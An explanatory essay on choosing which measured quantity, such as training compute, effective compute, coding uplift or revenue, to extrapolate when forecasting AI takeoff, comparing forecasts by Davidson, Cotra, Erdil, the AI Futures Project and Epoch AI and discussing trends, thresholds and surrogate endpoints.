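# Which Measured Quantity to Extrapolate When Forecasting AI Takeoff

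## What is being forecast, and which quantities could be extended towards it?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from strongly useful to far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Nobody can measure this in advance, so forecasters pick a quantity they can already measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the revenue of the AI industry. They extend its past growth into the future and argue that some outcome will arrive when the quantity reaches a certain level.

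Extrapolating different quantities gives very different forecasts. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extrapolated computing power adjusted for better algorithms. His model's median year for AI that can do practically all cognitive work was 2043, and AI took about three years to go from being able to take over a fifth of that work to being able to take over all of it. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, asks people who expect full automation of remote work within a few years "which trend do we extrapolate?" He extended the revenue of the chip designer NVIDIA until it matched his estimate of the world's wage bill for work that can be done remotely. At a constant growth rate, revenue reached that level in seven or eight years, around 2033. When it grew by a fixed number of dollars each quarter, it took centuries. Erdil himself expects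 growth to slow and puts his median at about twenty years. He doubts that AI progress will accelerate much until AI has already automated a large part of the economy, whereas in Davidson's model AI speeds up AI research well before that point.

### Dates and speeds

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, while a takeoff speed is a forecast of how long it will take to get from one level to the next. Two people can agree on timelines and disagree completely about takeoff speed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suspects in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this kind of disagreement is now common. She thinks many people who worry little about catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do) within a few years but a transformed world only much later.

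Cotra holds the date fixed to isolate the disagreement. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the classic fast view, AI improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including making chips, so the same progress takes years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect research to go modestly faster or to keep its present pace.

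Still, an earlier AGI tends to go with a faster takeoff. Davidson argues that if AGI is easy to build, getting there from weaker AI takes less extra computing power, and a company can supply much of it by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Early arrival also goes with fast takeoff in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI research automating itself by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo is less sure of the link, because he suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast too, given how many chips will have piled up by then.

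### The outcomes that forecasters aim at

A forecast's target is the outcome it predicts. The classic target for takeoff speed, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms vague. She adds that people with the shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff after it look longer. Later writers have tried to define the start and end points more precisely.

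Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling begins before that happens. Kokotajlo restates the test in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he objects to using output for this purpose at all. The word "slow" is misleading because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and the shortest doubling in *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano's list of the doublings of world output since the year 0, took 15 years.

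*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple case to show how little warning the test requires. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is the sum of human and AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81, about 1% of the total. Over those four years the total rose from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. This case therefore barely counts as slow takeoff, and anything much faster than a yearly tripling counts as fast. Christiano at first gave fast takeoff in this sense a probability of 30% and later raised it to 40–50%.

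Davidson defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Takeoff starts at 20% and ends at 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are also enough chips to run as many copies as the job needs, so an AI that can perform a task may still fall short of automating it. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a one-off success such as self-driving cars might reach 5%, and by 50% the world may already have changed beyond recognition. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, since about half of a world output of $100 trillion goes to labour and AI would be taking over a fifth of that. He also concedes that the percentage would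 be hard to measure. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a point that applies to every definition here, which is that progress can be gradual and continuous and still be alarmingly fast.

The AI Futures Project works with milestones inside AI companies:

- An Automated Coder (AC), in the August 2026 wording of the AI Futures Project, is an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 version of the model adds a budget: the AI may use 5% of the company's computing power.
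- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of its best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, it needs what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in practically every kind of mental work. As a working test, the group asks whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company.

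Artificial superintelligence comes after these milestones, and its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The AI Futures Project usually measures takeoff from AC, which involves automating one occupation in one company, while Davidson measures it from the automation of a fifth of all cognitive work. A forecast of AC in 2030 and a forecast of the first one-year doubling of world output in 2045 could both be correct. The AI Futures Project has also changed its own target. Its earlier headline milestone, the superhuman coder, had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best, thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, so a change of date between the two milestones partly reflects the change of target.

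### From money to output

None of these targets has a long series of past measurements, so forecasters extrapolate a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the target. The main proxies form a rough causal chain, in which each quantity helps produce the next or measures the same progress at a later stage.

1. Money is what companies spend on chips, electricity, data and staff in order to develop AI.
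2. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.
3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date: if a modern operation does the work of ten older ones, it counts as ten.
4. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text, a token being a word or part of one.
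5. Benchmark scores record how well models do on fixed sets of test problems, and an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many of them into one number per model.
6. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
7. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, and coding uplift is the same factor for software engineering alone.
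8. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress as a whole.
9. Revenue is what customers pay for AI, often given as a run rate, which You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, define as recent revenue extrapolated to a full year; world output is the value of everything that the world's economies produce.

The chain contains two feedback loops. In the first, AI helps researchers find better algorithms, the same chips yield more effective compute, the next model is more capable, and that model helps the researchers more. People who expect a fast takeoff emphasize this loop from uplift back to effective compute because it needs no new factories. In the second, revenue pays for more chips, and AI may later help to design and build them. Erdil emphasizes this wider loop because he expects AI research to run short of real-world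 data and computing power for experiments long before it runs short of ideas.

### Trend, link function and threshold

To extend a proxy towards a target, a forecaster needs a trend, a link function and a threshold. The trend gives the proxy's projected value at each future date. The link function is the assumed relation that converts a proxy value into a target value. The threshold is the proxy value at which the forecaster considers the target reached.

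Davidson's trend is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. His link function gives the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform at each level of effective compute, and his threshold is the level at which AI can perform all of them. Erdil's trend is NVIDIA's revenue, and his threshold is the total wages now paid for remote work. His link function is the simple assumption that remote work is fully automated at about the point where this revenue equals those wages.

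Forecasters can usually observe a quantity's trend but must guess much of the rest, and some quantities require more guessing than others. The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift partly because it requires less. In the simplest version of its method, the group estimates present uplift, the time in which uplift minus one doubles, and the uplift that an Automated Coder (AC) would provide. (It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means no help.) Uplift already measures help with coding, so relating it to a coding target takes fewer assumptions. The group is much less sure what time horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo wondered in 2025 whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years, and in its August 2026 update the group allows that no finite horizon may correspond to AC.

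Most of the trends in question are roughly exponential, which means that the quantity doubles in a fixed time, its doubling time. Forecasters draw them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, and exponential growth becomes a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. The time left is then

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value).

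If a hypothetical proxy stands at 1 today and the threshold is 1,000, it must double about ten times, which takes five years if the doubling time is six months and ten years if it is one year. Halfway through that period, the proxy stands at 32, about 3% of the threshold, so the target still looks remote on a linear scale. If the threshold is really 10,000, the forecaster's estimate of it was ten times too low, but the proxy needs only 3.3 more doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace.

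The link function matters more for speed. If the proxy still doubles every six months and the share of tasks AI can do is proportional to it, going from 20% of tasks to 100% requires a fivefold increase in the proxy, which takes 14 months. If every tenfold increase in the proxy instead adds 20 percentage points, the same rise requires four tenfold increases, which take more than six and a half years. The AI Futures Project uses a similar logarithmic relation between effective compute and the ECI. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, so steady exponential growth in effective compute produces a steady annual gain in the index.

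Some forecasters think that a trend will be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take six and a half years instead of ten. The formula allows infinitely many doublings within ten years, but real quantities stop short of that. World output followed a superexponential pattern for a long time. In Christiano's list, its doubling time shrinks from 1,000 years to 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years.

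## What makes a trend a good or bad guide to takeoff?

World output accelerated for most of two thousand years and then stopped accelerating, so a long record does not by itself make a trend a safe guide. Five properties matter when a forecaster chooses a proxy:

- steadiness: how little its growth rate has varied, and for how long
- causal closeness: how few steps lie between the proxy and the target
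- clarity of the threshold: how narrow the range of proxy values is at which the target might arrive
- accuracy of measurement: how near the published figures come to the proxy's true value
- resistance to gaming: how hard it is to raise the figure without bringing the target any nearer

No proxy does well on all five. Coding uplift, the AI Futures Project's favourite, has the clearest threshold, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says its growth also looks closer to exponential than the time horizon's. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already said that a solid uplift trend would be a significantly better guide than the time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, but the group had no such trend at that point.

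*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December 2025 post that launched the group's current model, suggests a rule of thumb for steadiness, which is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave a similar idea a mathematical form in 1993. If the present is a random moment in a trend's life, the chance that the trend will last at least c times as long again is 1/(1 + c). A three-year-old trend then has a one-in-two chance of lasting at least three more years and a one-in-four chance of lasting at least nine more. But forecasters tend to notice a trend during its most striking stretch, not at a random moment, so the rule probably overestimates slightly how long trends will last.

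### How errors move the arrival date

With x₀ for the proxy's present value, θ for the threshold and D for the doubling time in months, the formula for the time left comes from solving x₀ × 2^(T/D) = θ:

T = D × log₂(θ / x₀)

A quantity that is now x₀ and has doubling time D will reach a threshold θ after D × log₂(θ / x₀). If the true threshold is k times the forecaster's estimate θ, the date shifts by D × log₂ k, however far away the threshold is. An error of ΔD in the doubling time shifts the date by ΔD × log₂(θ / x₀), because the error recurs with every doubling still to come. With ten doublings left, a 20% error in D shifts the date by two doubling times, as much as a fourfold error in the threshold does. With two doublings left, the same error in D shifts it by only 0.4 of a doubling time, while the threshold error still shifts it by two.

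In a hypothetical case, two proxies both have the value 1 today. Proxy A grows very steadily, but nobody knows its threshold to within a factor of ten. Proxy B's threshold is known precisely, but its growth is so noisy that its doubling time could be anywhere from 8 to 16 months.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 8 to 16 months, best guess 12 |
| Threshold | 100 to 10,000, best guess 1,000 | 32 |
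| Time left today | 40 to 80 months, best guess 60 | 40 to 80 months, best guess 60 |
| Time left after three years at the best-guess pace | 4 to 44 months, best guess 24 | 16 to 32 months, best guess 24 |

Today the two proxies give the same forecast with the same uncertainty. Three years later, A's range is still 40 months wide, because A's growth doesn't show where its threshold lies. B's range has shrunk to 16 months, and the extra data would probably reduce the uncertainty in its doubling time as well. Noise can still distort B's forecast, which comes out seven months too early if the latest reading is 50% too high. Steadiness matters most when the target is many doublings away, and a clear threshold becomes more valuable as the target approaches.

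In the August 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a coding uplift of 2x today and 20x for an Automated Coder (AC), with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Using the full AI Futures Model's median of 32x for AC adds only three and a half months. The forecast is much more sensitive to today's uplift. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, would delay AC by nearly two years at the same doubling time.

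### What the figures measure, and who can bend them

A constant bias distorts a forecast less than a growing one. If a survey always doubles the true value of uplift minus one, the forecast is one doubling time too early, but the growth rate is right. If the exaggeration itself grows, the survey overstates growth. The AI Futures Project applies this distinction to Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. It expects employees to overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if the overestimate had been growing.

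*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two links in any measurement, one between the figure and the thing it measures, and another between that thing and what people care about. Loose links are good enough for ranking people, but not for working out how much better one person is than another. Whoever scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths, but a score of 6 out of 10 does not make someone 50% better than a person with 4. Sprinting is an exception, because a runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Football is more typical. Running speed is easy to measure and helps a player, but nobody could use it to work out how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional.

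Extrapolation requires a scale with meaningful magnitudes, because a doubling time is a claim about ratios. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold on the proxy's own scale. For example, forecasting AC from coding uplift doesn't require deciding whether an uplift of 4x represents twice as much ability as 2x. The forecast only requires that the trend continue and that AC arrive at an uplift of about 20x. The essay's objection applies more strongly to claims about takeoff speed, because how abrupt progress looks depends on the scale. Much the same series of models forms a nearly straight line on the ECI but a steep upward curve when plotted by time horizon.

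A measure is easiest to game when a company benefits from a high figure and also controls how the model is trained. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on very similar problems, but it can raise revenue only by getting customers to pay. Forecasters can also bias their own results unintentionally. The August update says its forecasters may have chosen parameter values that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing, but one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his values for uplift. A forecaster who can choose among several proxies, and choose the year in which each trend begins, has many ways to arrive at a date they already favoured.

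### Why steady quantities tend to be remote

The quantities that grow most steadily are often the furthest from the outcome being forecast. Inputs tend to be steady because companies order chips, sign power contracts and hire staff well in advance. Total spending is also a sum over many projects, so one cancelled data centre barely changes the total. Outcomes are less steady because an AI may have to master every step of a job before it replaces anyone, and customers need time to reorganise their work. Anthropic's revenue, which is closer to the outcome, has grown unevenly. By You and Bye's figures, the company's revenue run rate grew ninefold in 2025, or about threefold every six months, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

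This is only a tendency, though. Output per person in the United States is about as direct a measure of an economic outcome as there is, and it has grown at close to 2% a year since about 1870, apart from the Great Depression and the Second World War. Growth in inputs can also change suddenly. Kokotajlo thinks AI progress sped up in 2024 largely because companies began to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Reinforcement learning had used only a tiny share of their computing power before. Something that uses 1% of the total can increase its share a hundredfold at most, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. He therefore expected the pace to fall back towards its long-run average.

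In these cases, two features explain a quantity's steadiness better than its position in the causal chain does. Sums of many independent contributions tend to be steady wherever they are in the chain, and quantities close to a ceiling should soon depart from their past trends.

### When a proxy can stand in for the target

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades under the name of surrogate endpoints. Trials that measure deaths are slow, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and assume that a treatment that improves it will also save lives.

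The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so many doctors prescribed such drugs. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug and gave half of them the drug and half a placebo. The results, published in 1991, showed that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also cause fatal rhythms, which the count of extra beats did not capture.

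In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice had set out a criterion that covers this case. A surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Once doctors know the surrogate's value, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this test badly in CAST, where patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed died more often than patients on placebo. Extra beats did predict death among untreated patients, but the prediction failed once doctors began suppressing the beats with drugs.

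For AI, the "treatment" is whatever developers do to make models better. A proxy suffices if, once its value is known, it no longer matters how developers reached that value. This requires that developers have no easy way to raise the proxy without approaching the target, and that no important route to the target bypasses the proxy. Coding uplift might fail the second condition. Brendan Halstead, who also co-wrote the August update, points out that the group does not use research taste as an indicator of timelines. Yet in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched expert humans on a set of research-taste tasks. If taste improves early, AI research could speed up more than one would expect from a coding trend.

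A proxy can also share a cause with the target without being a step toward it. A commenter under the December 2025 post suggested that this is true of the time horizon, with general capability driving both the horizon and the speed-up of AI research. Some arguments for a superexponential horizon, such as the argument that it must become infinite once AI beats people at tasks of every length, concern only how the horizon responds to capability. They give no reason to expect capability itself to arrive sooner.

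The commenter's example has four levels of capability, with today's AI at level 1. Forecasters assume the horizon grows exponentially, so they expect AC at level 4, where the horizon would reach the required length. They then learn that the horizon grows superexponentially and will reach that length at level 2. Moving AC to level 2 is right only if the horizon and the research speed-up are perfectly linked. If they are unrelated, AC stays at level 4, and if they are partially linked, it falls between levels 2 and 4.

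One of the model's developers replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence of AC, so it makes sense to define the requirement as a horizon length. That works if forecasters chose the required length independently of the curve's shape, but Kokotajlo suspects the two are hard to separate. With his settings, switching from superexponential to exponential horizon growth moved AC from 2029 to 2034. He doubted that he should keep the required length fixed, though, because the switch also changes what a horizon of a given length means.

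### Extending the line or modelling its drivers

The simplest forecast plots a proxy against time on a logarithmic chart and extends the straight line. The AI Futures Project thinks this leaves out too much, because growth in chips, investment, energy and staff will probably slow, which would bend the line down, while AI's help with research would bend it up. Its December model therefore relates the time horizon to effective compute and separately forecasts how fast effective compute will grow. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr gives another reason to look at inputs. If all algorithmic progress ultimately depends on computing power, exponential growth in computing power keeps the line straight, and a slowdown in that growth would slow algorithmic progress too. Perhaps only part of algorithmic progress depends on computing power in this way, as joelbkr concedes.

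Another commenter under the December post defended the straight line, at least until shortly before AC, citing Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Up to about 2010, chip progress fitted the industry's yearly revenue and investment rather poorly, cumulative investment much better, and calendar time slightly better still. Someone asked why a moderate change in investment would not bend the trend if a huge change would break it. The commenter guessed that many forces push the line up or down and roughly cancel unless one becomes very large, and that some progress has to happen in sequence, which takes time however much anyone spends.

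Others in the thread were less convinced. One cited a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues that compared two rules across 62 technologies. Under the generalised Moore's law, a technology improves exponentially with time, while under Wright's law its cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Wright's law did slightly better. Another participant doubted the analogy because chips follow an industrial learning curve, whereas a model's time horizon depends on the scale of its inputs. This participant argued that inputs therefore belong on the horizontal axis.

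Past data do little to distinguish Wright's law from a calendar rule, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law gives a cost of a × Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative production and a and w are constants. If Q grows as e^(gt), the cost is a × e^(−wgt), which is also an exponential in time, so the two rules fit equally well as long as g stays constant. If g halves, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall half as fast, while the calendar rule predicts no change in the rate.

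For a forecast of a year or two, while inputs keep growing at their recent pace, it is hard to do better than extending the straight line. A model of the drivers needs more parameters, and the AI Futures Project admits that many of its own are intuitive guesses. Its December model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model did, and the group attributed more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence. Takeoff is harder to forecast without modelling the drivers, because AI's contribution to research may change g by a large factor during takeoff. Even the defender of the straight line expected AI to start speeding up its own development slightly before AC, and thought that forecasts of AGI must account for this.

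## How far do training compute and effective compute take a forecast?

Training compute has one of the longest and steadiest public records of any driver of AI progress, and the first detailed models of takeoff relied on it. Researchers estimate it in two main ways. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, they use the rule that each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes about six operations per token:

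training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer publishes neither figure, researchers instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice.

Outsiders have to guess even these inputs for the leading closed models of 2026, because the developers publish no figures. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, starts from 300 megawatts of power for Anthropic's model Mythos. That would run about 200,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together can perform 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure for a model that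 is probably Mythos 5 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028, or growth of nearly fourfold a year. The largest known run in Epoch AI's list is still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Spending on training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two rates account for all of the growth in training compute.

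Some of that growth can't go on for long. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest run needs a share of the world's chips that roughly doubles every year. Epoch still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

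### The largest run and the best model

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, than for post-training, which then teaches it to do useful work. New post-training methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and let developers match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, reaching the same performance still takes $2 million of post-training, but pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million.

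OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the post-training data and the computing power for experiments. Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 56. The largest training runs kept growing at about that pace, but they often produced models that were no better than smaller competitors.

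A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to extend the compute of the largest run or that of the best model, which have been two different series since 2024. Both series cover only the final training run, so they leave out most of the compute a company uses for research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders cannot check this because there is no published figure for GPT-6 Astra. According to Globaïa, METR ruled out a faster rise in compute as the cause of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

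### Biological anchors

Even a perfect compute series needs a threshold. The best-known attempt to find one is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect like the industrial revolution's, using the methods of 2020. She started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person takes about a billion seconds to grow up, so her lowest anchor is the brain's computation over that period, 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest is the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put most of her probability on anchors between the two, which assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and differ mainly in how long the AI must wait to find out whether it did a task well.

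She then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and calculated for each year the probability that the largest affordable run would be big enough. Her median was around 2050. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or about 56 doublings. Even with a doubling every six months, going from the lowest to the highest would take about 28 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to estimating AGI's compute needs from the brain's in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation a task requires depends on the algorithm, and nobody knows which algorithm will produce AGI, so the brain's computation is almost no evidence about the AI's. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used a similar comparison in 1988 and expected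 human-level machines around 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, the field advances by finding quite different ways to use compute, which make the old requirement irrelevant.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to set rough bounds, not to pick a year. If the methods of 2020 would have worked with enough compute, better methods can only lower the requirement, so a new paradigm would make the date earlier. This is a reasonable defence of an upper bound, but in making it Karnofsky concedes most of Yudkowsky's point about the median. Grok 4's training compute was about 500 times the childhood figure, yet the model did not transform the economy. Its training compute would have to be over a hundred trillion times larger to reach the evolutionary figure. The compute series alone does not show where the threshold lies between the two figures.

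### Effective compute and Davidson's gap

Cotra's requirement is in operations as of 2020, so a forecaster must convert later operations into the same unit. This is what effective compute does. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. In two years the largest run will use 25 times as many operations, and each will do the work of nine of today's:

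10²⁶ × 5² × 3² = 2.25 × 10²⁸ of today's FLOP.

Effective compute has grown 225-fold, although the chips have performed only 25 times as many operations.

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy uses effective compute to forecast takeoff speed as well as dates. His median estimate of the training compute needed for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also estimates the effective compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform only a fifth of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times), but he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

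To estimate how long the gap takes to cross, Davidson adds the growth rates, in orders of magnitude per year, of software, chip performance per dollar and spending on the largest run. Without any help from AI, these average 0.5 a year in total, so the crossing takes eight years. Treating bottlenecks in human investment more carefully lengthens this to about twelve. When AI starts to automate research and the wider economy, the time falls to about five years. When he runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain parameters, the median drops to about three years, partly because the gap can't be large if AGI is easy to build, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The crossing takes less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth.

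Takeoff is short in the model because of feedback, but its length also depends heavily on the gap, for which Davidson has only weak evidence from biology and machine learning. He also acknowledges that the model leaves out data, training environments, and delays between developing an AI and deploying it.

### How fast does efficiency grow?

Davidson assumed that software efficiency was doubling about once a year. Later estimates are higher, and they differ a great deal.

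The standard figure is about threefold a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's average error L from its number of parameters N and tokens of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. An adjusted formula represents better algorithms by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The fitted growth rates show how much less compute a later developer needs to reach the same error.

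Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance with a capability score fitted from many benchmarks, the method behind the ECI. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The calculation depends on k, the number of points a model gains when its compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. Frontier models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained, and the average k was 0.168, so the annual saving was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The range is so wide because k is in the exponent. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives about 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20.

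MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contains the highest of these estimates. Its author, Aaron Scher, tracked the least compute that had sufficed to reach each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index. Between 2023 and 2025, the median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. The rate varied widely between scores. The compute requirement fell 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45, but only 2.1-fold at 50. Scher's overall guess for the next year was a 20-fold decline, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

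In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. But the critic also predicted that the training compute needed to reach one score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year, and agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

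Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured error in predicting text and left out post-training. Scher measured catching up, which takes less compute than reaching a capability first. A company can catch up through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But the larger model had to exist first, so distillation spreads existing capabilities without giving the leading company a more capable model for the same compute. Scher's figures are therefore a better guide to how quickly capabilities spread than to how soon takeoff begins.

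The author of the Epoch essay settles on tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says the guess might change from day to day. Combining the lower and higher estimates with fivefold growth in compute gives:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute over two years | Time to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 225x | 3.4 years |
| 6x | 900x | 2.7 years |
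| 16x | 6,400x | 2.1 years |
| 60x | 90,000x | 1.6 years |

These times assume no acceleration from AI, yet all are well below the eight years in Davidson's corresponding calculation. A twentyfold disagreement about annual efficiency changes the crossing time by only a factor of two, while Davidson's range for the gap, one to eight orders of magnitude, changes it by a factor of eight.

Dates are more sensitive to the assumed growth in efficiency, because it affects both the growth rate and the starting point. If efficiency has grown threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If growth continued at the same rates, the largest run would reach Davidson's 10³⁶ in 2031. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, Grok 4's run was equivalent to 5 × 10³¹, and the date moves to early 2028.

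### Gains that come only with scale

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they made training about eight times more efficient, whereas the threefold annual estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

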